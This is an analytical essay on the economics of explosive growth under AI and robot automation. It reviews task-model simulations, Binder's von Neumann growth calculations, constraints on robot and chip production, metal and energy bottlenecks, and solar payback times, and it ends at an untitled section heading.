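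### Where the slow scenario leads

Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth ends up at the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set by introspection at 0.5 percent a year. In the intermediate case, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

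For this middle case, they calculate Φ (phi), the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in research spending eventually raises income per person. Research spending grows with both income and population, so if the population grows at rate n, income per person eventually grows at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

The March draft puts Φ at 0.95 if the past pattern continues. With population growth of 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19 percent a year. The figure would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 49 percent if Φ were 0.98. At 1 or above, growth would keep accelerating without limit, and if Moore's law applied everywhere, Φ would be about 2. The slow scenario therefore also leads to extraordinary growth eventually, but growth reaches only about 3 percent by 2080. If the past pattern continues, nobody could tell the three cases apart for the next 75 years.

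Jones (2026) does not expect AI to be a minor technology. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his published essay, he says that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. The article discloses that he has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026. The company approached him after he finished the essay.

### Will automation keep to its old pace?

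Coey objects that the model leaves out much of what is new about AI. In the model, one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but companies would presumably aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish AI research from any other kind. Its parameters come from decades of data, but the best evidence about AI comes from the past few years. For example, if AI helps scientists combine earlier discoveries, the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise more slowly than it has in the past.

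The first objection is weaker than it looks, because companies have always had reason to work on their most expensive steps, so the historical pace already reflects that effort. The others are more serious. The data for American business end in 2023, and AI has sped up some AI research since then. Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a better one.

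He also points out that machines can help people with tasks instead of replacing them. This could raise growth even if some tasks always needed people. If AI helped nurses and electricians become 5 percent more productive every year, growth would eventually settle at about 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

Bayesian Investor makes the bolder claim that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and argues that σ will then hardly matter because the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy.

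Claude Fable 5.2's big improvement at controlling a simulated robot gives this some support, but a simulated robot doesn't have to find old wiring behind a wall. Jones's slides cite self-driving cars as a warning. Robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. A general-purpose AI might learn to handle unusual situations much faster than those early systems did, but businesses would still have to build and install the robots.

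Bayesian Investor also sets aside tasks that growth doesn't require, such as sport and perhaps dementia care. This makes sense when forecasting the output of steel or robots. But GDP includes whatever people pay for, so if they spend much of their income on human carers, care will hold down measured growth even while factories expand rapidly.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing extremely fast and that a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth. But they think double-digit growth is unlikely because it would require several things at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, including AI research that speeds up technology in general. People would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, and firms would need both buyers and a reason to invest. AI-driven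 cyberattacks would also have to stay rare enough not to destroy much of the gain.

They suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. If income doubles in 15 years, growth averages only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say it isn't a forecast. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

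This arithmetic helps catch careless predictions, but it is not evidence against fast growth. A hundredfold increase in 30 years sounds absurd partly because it has never happened, but no economy has yet been able to automate nearly all its work.

### If one task in twenty still needs people

Binder replies to the weak-links argument that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose workers are spread evenly across 20 tasks and machines take over 19 of them. Everyone can then work on the last task, which gets 20 times as many workers. If the machines can do 20 times as much of each of the other tasks, total output rises twentyfold.

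The table of free tasks above holds the inputs to the other tasks fixed. On that assumption, with σ = 0.3, making 95 percent of costs free raises output only 3.6 times. If the freed workers move to the remaining task, 20 times as much of it gets done and output rises about 72 times. Binder's twentyfold increase is the result for the most pessimistic value of σ, zero, at which more of one task can't make up for any shortage of another.

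Something similar has already happened on a small scale in radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes in his slides that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, so when a machine helps with it, they can spend more time on the rest.

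Output would rise twentyfold if people kept one in twenty of the tasks they do today, but by much less if they kept one in twenty of all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people now do only 19 percent of tasks. Cutting that share to 5 percent would put 3.8 times as many workers on each remaining task. The share would have to fall to about 1 percent to put 20 times as many on each.

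Workers may also be unable to move quickly into the tasks that haven't been automated. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week, and some of these tasks may need rare talent or a long apprenticeship. AI could speed up training, and over 20 years new workers could train for these tasks from the start, so this looks more like a delay than a permanent limit. Scarce land or minerals would be a harder problem, because extra workers can't create more of them. Moll and Imas include scarce physical inputs among the things that could keep growth below double digits.

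Economists who use task models already allow for workers moving between tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people shift to the remaining human tasks whenever machines take over a task, and this accounts for much of the growth. Growth stays slow in their cautious scenario because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly. Binder's argument is therefore a good answer to calculations that hold the other inputs fixed, but it doesn't refute the simulations.

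### How fast the last tasks would have to go

Whether machines will eventually do every essential task makes an enormous difference to the distant future. For the next few decades, though, the more important question is how fast they take over the tasks that remain. If capital's share of income stays stable, Jones and Tonetti's equations give a simple approximation:

growth in output per worker ≈ x/(1 − σ) − 0.1 percentage points

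x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The small deduction is their estimate for everything else, including how fast people improve at their own tasks. The table uses σ = 0.3 and starts with people doing 19 percent of tasks, as they did in 2023.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth in output per worker | Years until people do 5 percent of tasks | Years until people do 1 percent |
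| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 percent (American business since 1950) | 2.3 percent | 79 | 173 |
| 4.2 percent (computer industry, 1987 to 2017) | 5.9 percent | 32 | 70 |
| 10 percent | 14 percent | 13 | 29 |
| 20 percent | 28 percent | 7 | 15 |

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth would require machines to take over about 3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, almost twice the historical pace. Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040 would require them to take over about 21 percent each year, roughly twelve times the historical pace. Using a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3 would lower the growth rates in the table by only about an eighth, so the assumed pace of automation matters much more than the choice between these two values.

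The faster rows also assume that businesses can build enough machines to do all the newly automated work. We don't know which row describes the economy today, because Jones and Tonetti's measurements for American business end in 2023, when AI systems could do very little work without supervision. Researchers could repeat the count for 2024 to 2026, preferably with experts in each industry checking the AI's judgements.

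## How fast could machines build more machines?

If machines took over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, people would have to build most of those machines at first, and the number of human workers hardly changes from one year to the next. But once robots could run the mines, steelworks and robot factories, the workforce could grow as fast as the factories, and physical output could grow much faster than it ever has.

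### Why a fixed workforce holds back growth

Suppose a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists. An eleventh lathe adds very little, because nobody is free to run it. A whole economy works in much the same way. In a textbook model where machines and buildings account for a third of all income, doubling them without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling the workers as well would double output.

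Binder argues that this is why rich countries add so little to their capital (the machines, buildings and other equipment used in production). Americans consume about four-fifths of what they make, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. If the workshop could order a robot machinist with each new lathe, buying many more lathes would be worthwhile, and the economy could grow without new inventions. Economists' usual conclusion that growth in rich countries depends on new ideas rests on the assumption that nobody can manufacture workers.

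The robots would have to be cheap. Binder imagines one that costs $30,000 to make and works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour:

$30 × 24 hours × 365 days = $262,800 a year

$30,000 ÷ $262,800 = 0.114 years, or about six weeks

A much worse robot could still be a good investment. One that cost $100,000 and worked half as fast as a person would pay for itself in about nine months. It would also need computing, but Binder estimates that one AI server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking of about 130 full-time workers. That is only about $3,300 per worker, if Carlsmith's middle estimate of the computing a brain needs is right.

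This doesn't mean that the number of robots could double every six weeks, because the calculation compares the cost of a robot with a human wage, and wages would fall as robots multiplied. To keep doubling the number of robots, someone would also have to keep doubling the robot factories, the steelworks that supply them and the power stations that run both. So we need to know what each industry uses from the others.

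### An economy with two industries

Input-output tables are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

We can see how such tables lead to a growth rate by imagining an economy that makes only steel and machines, with robots doing all the work for free:

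- A machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in the machine works makes two new machines a year.
- Each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel.

Suppose the economy has 100 machines, 50 in the steelworks and 50 in the machine works. The steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, which is exactly what the machine works needs to make 100 new machines. The economy therefore makes one new machine a year for each machine it has. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, the total grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year and doubles every 8.3 months. No other split can sustain this growth rate, because with more machines in the steelworks some steel would go unused, and with fewer the machine works would run short of steel.

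If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 10 of every 100 new ones are replacements, so the growth rate falls to 0.9 per year and the doubling time rises to 9.2 months.

This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find it for any number of industries. For each product, we write

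yearly output = amount used up in production + amount that replaces worn-out capital + g × amount in use as capital

and then look for the mix of industries at which the same growth rate, g, works for every product. In the example, the machine equation is 100 = 0 + 10 + 0.9 × 100.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Binder applies this method to the American economy. He divides the 2017 tables, the latest detailed ones, into 398 industries and adds two more, one that makes robots and one that sells computing. He counts $34 trillion of capital, including roads, water systems and public power stations. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work with 2017 methods, that nobody invents anything further, and that the economy neither trades abroad nor consumes any of its output.

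The table shows how each added cost changes the growth rate. The middle column assumes that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance.

| Costs included | Today's working hours | Around the clock, with stops | Never stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
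| Plus construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Paying for robots and computing makes little difference to growth, because together they account for only about 2 percent of this economy's output. But if they cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the middle column would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, a cut of about 40 percent. Binder's later article describes the effect of a tenfold increase as not significant, despite these figures of his own.

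He doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas producers need per unit of output, as a rough allowance for poorer deposits and the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

The last step allows for an average wait of one month before new equipment starts producing and six months for buildings. The same wait means losing more output in a fast-growing economy, because the idle capital could have been making more capital.

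Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns, growing at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year and doubling every 9 to 14 months. His free-labour result doesn't depend on some peculiarity of American industry. He repeated the calculation for other rich countries with less detailed data, and the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 for the United States on the same data. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable.

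In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, up from 1 percent today, and construction 20 percent, up from 5 percent. Such an economy would need almost no restaurants or hospitals.

### Getting there from today's economy

The starting mix of machines affects how fast the economy grows. Suppose our two-industry economy begins with 90 machines in the steelworks and only 10 in the machine works, and nobody can move machines between them. At first, the economy makes only 20 new machines a year. If every new machine goes to the machine works, the two industries balance after about 13 months, with 90 machines each. An economy that started with 50 in each would have 300 machines by then, instead of 180.

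The United States is in a similar position, because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make other machines. Binder modelled the transition with 71 broader industries and didn't let consumption fall below today's level. In the model, output of machinery and metals can double within months, because so little of the economy makes them now. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital.

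This gives his estimate that electricity would take four years to double and two more to double again. Without construction delays, the first doubling would take 2.4 years. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Binder also built a simpler model to see how much investors' eagerness would matter. Total output doubles in about five years if they put 13 percent of national income into a self-expanding robot industry every year, and in just twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent, because the industry soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

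The timelines in these models start when AI and robots can do all the work and companies know how to build automated plants. Getting to that point could take much longer than the transition itself.

### Factories designed for robots

Binder's main calculation is cautious in that it keeps production methods that companies chose when labour was expensive and people had to be on site. Robots don't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or cabs in their trucks. He estimates that removing such things would raise the growth rate to 0.88, with plants running around the clock and construction as fast as the best current examples.

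The other improvements he considers are less certain. AI might manage every plant about as well as the best ones. Companies might also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor choice in an economy that doubles every year, because after ten years it would be a tiny part of the capital stock. Where robot labour is cheap, it can also make sense to use more workers and fewer specialised machines. Combining all of these gives a rate of about 1.3.

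The last idea led Binder to look at old input-output tables. He found that the von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with expensive equipment. A 1947 steel mill needs many more workers than a modern one but less capital per tonne, so it might suit an economy that can manufacture workers. When he let each of 97 comparable industries use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and added most of the other improvements, the rate rose to between 1.7 and 1.8.

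His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. I put less weight on this than on the main result. The growth rate of the 1947 economy comes from data, but nobody has run a 1947 steel mill with robots, and some of the estimates about cheaper machines are little more than educated guesses.

### AI as the foreman

AI may first increase physical production by directing human workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this as the first of three stages. Robots replace the workers in the second stage, and molecular machines replace the robots in the third.

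In the first stage, workers might wear a camera and an earpiece so that an AI could tell them how to do each job better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make each worker about twice as productive. Better-run companies would roughly triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains multiply to 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

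The threefold estimate looks too high to me. Binder finds that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 percent more than an average one from the same inputs, and he thinks better management and similar improvements could close only about a third of that gap. That would raise output by about 17 percent, though this figure and the threefold estimate may measure somewhat different things. Making ten times as many cars also takes ten times as much steel, and better direction of workers can't get that from mines and furnaces that already run near capacity. AI direction could still help a lot in construction, where people spend much of their time waiting for parts or for each other.

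For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year. First, American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running plants day and night under good AI management might halve that. Second, they calculate that a $100,000 robot could earn back its cost in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the price of a robot doesn't cover the cost of building new factories quickly, then shorten it to about a year because AI would make design and management cheap. Binder's more detailed study gives a similar answer, but it is only partly independent because he suggested the first method to them.

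They expect growth to speed up as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. In many industries, costs halve after output doubles a few times, so they guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Davidson and Hadshar think that in the final stage the number of machines could double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to build power stations or chip factories. The comparison shows that complex things can copy themselves quickly in good conditions, but it doesn't show that an industrial economy could. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

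### Advanced chips

Binder's tables may hide a shortage of advanced chips. He has data on capital for only about 70 groups of industries, so he gives each of the 398 industries the average for its group. He therefore treats chip factories, which need some of the most expensive equipment in the world, like other makers of computers and electronics.

The number of chips the robots would need depends mostly on how much computing power it takes to replace a human brain. The table uses Carlsmith's range for this and assumes that 20 million robots work at the same time, with NVIDIA's Rubin servers providing the computing power.

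| Operations per second for each robot | Servers needed | AI chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 1,400 | 11,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 140,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 million | 110 million |

Today's chipmakers could easily supply the middle row. In the bottom row, chips could limit the whole expansion, and Binder's case with tenfold costs is not extreme enough to cover that possibility.

Sales of AI computing power have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. But part of this growth came from better chip designs, which Binder's calculation excludes, and part from using factory capacity that had gone to phones and laptops. Without these two sources, chipmakers would have to double their factories and lithography machines about once a year. ASML's planned increase of 30 percent for 2028 is far below that, though that plan relies on human workers.

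Binder doubts that chips would be the main bottleneck. They account for a small share of the capital needed in the economy he models, so it could spend far more on them and start many factories at once to make up for long building times. Building in parallel works for later doublings, but it can't make the first new factories open sooner. He acknowledges that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden within a broader industry category. Companies could also use older chips that don't require ASML's most advanced machines, though the older chips would use more electricity.

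### Copper and other metals

Miners use up the best ore first. In 1900 the average copper ore contained about 2 percent copper, and today it contains about 0.5 percent. Halving the copper content means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal.

Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's capital would then require about another 800 million tonnes, and miners would have to turn to lower-grade ore.

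| Capital compared with today | Copper in the poorest ore used | Mining capital needed per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 0.37 percent | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 0.25 percent | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15 percent | 3.3 times |

This barely affects his growth rate. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital per tonne, the rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, because these mines are a small part of the economy.

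But this calculation doesn't account for ore running out. Ten times today's copper would be 8 billion tonnes, while geologists put the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. In rock with less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming grains of ore, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every 14 months would grow tenfold in less than four years, so it would soon face this problem.

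A machine-building economy that ran short of copper would probably switch to aluminium, which makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Copper shortages would force engineers to redesign many products, which would slow growth for a while but probably not stop it. Iron matters more to an economy made of machinery, and it is abundant. Even the poorest ore that miners use contains about half as much iron as the richest.

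Robots also need strong magnets, which contain rare-earth metals. According to Policy Gradients' *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, electric cars already use as much of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths each year as 26 million humanoid robots would need. This suggests the world could supply the first tens of millions of robots, but not necessarily the hundreds of millions in Binder's eighth year. Because China produces nearly all the heavy rare earths, other countries could run short much sooner.

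### How quickly can we build factories?

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant might take six to ten months.

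Binder's six-month wait for buildings corresponds to about a year of construction, because materials arrive throughout the project and so wait half that time on average. If the wait were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, his growth rate before the mining adjustment would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the economy would still double in 18 months. Delays would have to be very long to bring growth down to near today's 2 percent.

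Wartime production gives some idea of how fast people can expand industry without robots. Denain and Rivière report that American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Production of synthetic rubber rose even faster, but building that industry from almost nothing took four years. In these cases governments moved workers and factories from other industries, such as carmaking. If every industry had to double at once, there would be no other industries to take them from.

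Denain and Rivière also looked at which robot parts would run out first. A motor spins too fast and too weakly to lift a limb, so most joints need a set of precision gears called a reducer. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 reducers. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands with many separately driven fingers would require even more gears.

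If demand for humanoids suddenly soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers clearly could reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This is somewhat slower than Binder's transition, but they assume that humans do all the management and labor, with no robots building robots.

### Does it matter that the data are in dollars?

Input-output tables record steel in dollars instead of tonnes, and prices in an automated economy would be very different. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the price changes only the unit in which we measure steel. In our two-industry example, the economy would double every 8.3 months whether we priced steel at $1,000 or $5,000 a tonne.

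The dollar figures are misleading when an industry makes many different things. The tables treat a dollar's worth of bulldozer and a dollar's worth of lithography machine as interchangeable. If the bulldozer factories could expand quickly and the lithography factories couldn't, the average would hide the difference.

Such averaging doesn't seem to inflate Binder's result. His free-labour rate for the United States rises slightly as the tables get more detailed, from 0.54 with 45 industries to 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. But even a table with 398 industries is too coarse to reveal a shortage of one kind of gear or mirror.

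Prices can distort the figures in other ways. Ireland appears able to double its output in seven months only because multinational companies report profits there that they earned with factories elsewhere.

### The robots of late 2026

Binder's assumed cost of $30,000 looks reasonable. The Chinese company AgiBot took in almost $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, or less if AgiBot also earned money from other products. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Tesla told investors that the cost of making its Optimus robot is heading towards that of the Cybercab, its small robotaxi, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

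Humanoid robot output is growing fast from a very low base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites two worldwide counts, of 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's count of more than 30,000 from China alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Even the highest figure is far below the 20 million robots in the fourth year of Binder's transition.

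Tesla plans to expand much faster. It was making several hundred robots a week in September, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Production would have to double roughly every three months to reach that target. Musk expects a slow start. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and he told investors that output would depend on the weakest part of the supply chain, according to Yi's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026).

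The robots differ most from Binder's assumptions in what they can do. Counterpoint, a market research firm, found that most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that greet or serve people in places like theme parks and shops. In factories and warehouses, companies were still testing whether humanoids could do the work, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that Optimus robots can't apply what they have learned to new tasks and that their hands break. Tesla now expects to deliver its first robots to other companies in late 2027. The Chinese carmaker XPeng and the American company Boston Dynamics face similar problems, according to Lambert.

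Binder answers that the missing ingredient is intelligence, which he assumes in his scenario. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks that have no sense of touch. He argues that an AI clever enough to do any remote job could do a great deal with clumsy hands, and that engineers could redesign the work to need less dexterity.

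This is persuasive for the robots' failure to generalise but less so for their broken hands. Even so, robots with fragile hands might pay for themselves quickly. Suppose a pair of hands costs $5,000 and lasts only 1,000 hours. A robot working around the clock would need about nine pairs a year, at a cost of about $44,000. That would lengthen Binder's six-week payback time by only about a week. Fragile hands would be a more serious problem if they broke during dangerous work, or if nobody could make enough of them.

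Some tasks may take longer to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, the twentyfold growth that Binder thinks possible would take only about five years at a doubling time of 14 months. After that, the economy would need machines for the remaining tasks too.

### Possible and likely

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. An Effective Altruism Forum member who shared it commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". I think this is right about the calculations, because a von Neumann rate is a maximum, and we can't tell from it how fast growth will actually be.

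Binder argues that competition between countries would push them to reinvest, and that it also puts pressure on rules against AI. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. At a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years, and could use that output to make weapons.

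He also writes that anyone who predicts slow growth is really predicting that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". This goes too far, because people could have the technology and still not want, or not allow, an economy that consists mostly of machinery. But his work does answer the common objection that the time it takes to make steel, machines and buildings would by itself keep growth near 2 percent, even if robots could do all the work.

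The next evidence about the robots should come in the first half of 2027, when Counterpoint expects their use in logistics, electronics and car factories to grow more noticeably. But sorting parcels or fitting car parts is much easier than running a mine or rebuilding a blast furnace, and a self-expanding economy would need robots that could do the harder jobs too.

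## Could energy supply keep up with an automated economy?

Robots that could run a mine or rebuild a blast furnace would need a lot of power. The world's energy supply was just over 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts, and 86 percent of it came from fossil fuels, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Supply grew by 1.7 percent that year. At that rate, it would double in 41 years. Solar electricity grew by 30 percent, enough to double every 2.6 years, but it made up only 8.7 percent of all electricity. Neither rate would keep up with an economy that doubled every year and needed energy in proportion.

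### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a solar panel is how long it must run to produce the energy it took to build. Suppose a panel takes 500 kilowatt-hours to build and produces 500 kilowatt-hours a year, so its payback time is one year. If the owners of such panels use all the power to make more panels, the number grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year and doubles every 8.3 months, and it could not grow faster even if labour and machines were free. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because the new panels help to build the next ones.

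In practice people want energy for other things too, and old panels wear out. The growth rate is then

g = s/T − d

where T is the payback time in years, s is the share of output that goes into new panels, and d is the share of panels that wear out each year. If T is one year, half the output goes into new panels and 4 percent of them wear out, the growth rate is 0.46 a year and the doubling time is 18 months.

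Solar panels in good locations now generate the energy used to make them in about a year, but some analysts think a complete renewable system, with its storage and power lines, would take much longer. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, cites two estimates that such a system would return only about five times the energy invested in it. If the equipment lasts 25 years, it would take five years to return that energy. Even an economy that reinvested all its energy could then grow at a continuous rate of only 16% a year, doubling every 4.3 years. Lemoine also cites researchers who think the return is much higher and still rising.

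In Lemoine's model, solar panels can drive growth without new technology if robots make both the panels and more robots, provided the panels produce enough energy relative to the inputs used to make them. Abundant energy does not necessarily make people much richer, though. In one simulation without robots, the number of panels grew explosively while output per person grew by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, because labour was still scarce.

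### Replacing fossil fuels with solar power

In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates a payback time for every industry. For steel, this is how long the steelworks must run to make all the steel that goes into replacing them, including the steel their suppliers use. Each payback time limits the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest the economy can grow.

| | Today's energy sources | All-electric economy with solar power |
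| --- | --- | --- |
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback time, electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

The table assumes that robots do all the work, plants run around the clock, and nobody builds offices or canteens. The rate of 1.15 is higher than Binder's earlier figure of 0.88 for a similar economy, apparently because the higher rate leaves out construction delays.

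Energy has the longest payback times in both columns, so Binder calls it the most tightly bottlenecked sector. With today's sources, its payback time of 41 days would still allow a growth rate of 9 a year, far above the whole economy's maximum of 1.15. Binder finds that even free energy would raise that maximum only to about 1.5, because the industries that make steel and machine tools would then limit growth. But with solar power, the electricity industry alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the rate for the whole economy.

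An automated economy would probably run mostly on fossil fuels in its first years, because solar panels still produce too little energy. They now produce about 0.3 terawatts on average worldwide, so their output would have to double about six times to match today's total energy supply. If it doubled every 17 months, that would take eight and a half years. It might take less time, because electric machines waste less energy. An electric car, for example, needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car.

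### The least energy that steel and aluminium need

Making materials with less energy would shorten payback times, but physics limits how far this can go. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy whatever method we use. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, which measures how much useful work a chemical change requires or releases.

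The minimum energy needed to make steel is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram, and steelmakers typically use about 13. For aluminium, the minimum is 29 and typical use is 76, although the 76 includes energy that power stations lose when they generate the electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

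Copper's common ores, by contrast, contain sulfur, which gives off energy when it reacts with oxygen, so the chemical reactions could in principle run without outside energy. Producing copper still takes about 37 megajoules per kilogram, largely because miners have to crush so much low-grade ore.

A superintelligence could therefore cut the energy used per kilogram of steel or aluminium by at most about half compared with the best plants. It could save much more energy by using less metal.

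### A solar panel made of plastic film

An ordinary solar panel weighs about 11 kilograms per square metre, mostly because it has to survive 25 years outdoors. Since long-lasting equipment is a poor investment in a fast-growing economy, Binder designed a panel to last only one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average:

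4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

The rest of the system takes longer to pay back. The table covers a version of the system that stores power for use at night and transmits it 1,000 kilometres.

| Part of the system | Days of output needed to pay back its energy |
| --- | --- |
| Panels, with extra ones to cover losses | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 6.6 |
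| Batteries | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.4 |

The batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. They lose almost half the energy but consist mostly of cheap iron ore. The total would fall to 4.3 days if the factories stood next to the panels and rise to 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away.

These payback times leave out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a smelter makes aluminium for decades. But if everything doubles every two weeks, the average smelter is less than three weeks old and has produced very little. The faster the growth, the more of each factory's energy cost falls on each panel. For the 1,000-kilometre system, Binder's equation is

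g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day and 154g is the extra payback time, in days, due to the factories. The solution is g = 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. The time it takes to process materials and build factories lengthens this to 16 days.

Binder calculated doubling times for four versions, with and without storage and long power lines. Even when he added up to 12 days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, they stayed between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the 1,000-kilometre system would double in 32 days before any delays.

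### What is untested

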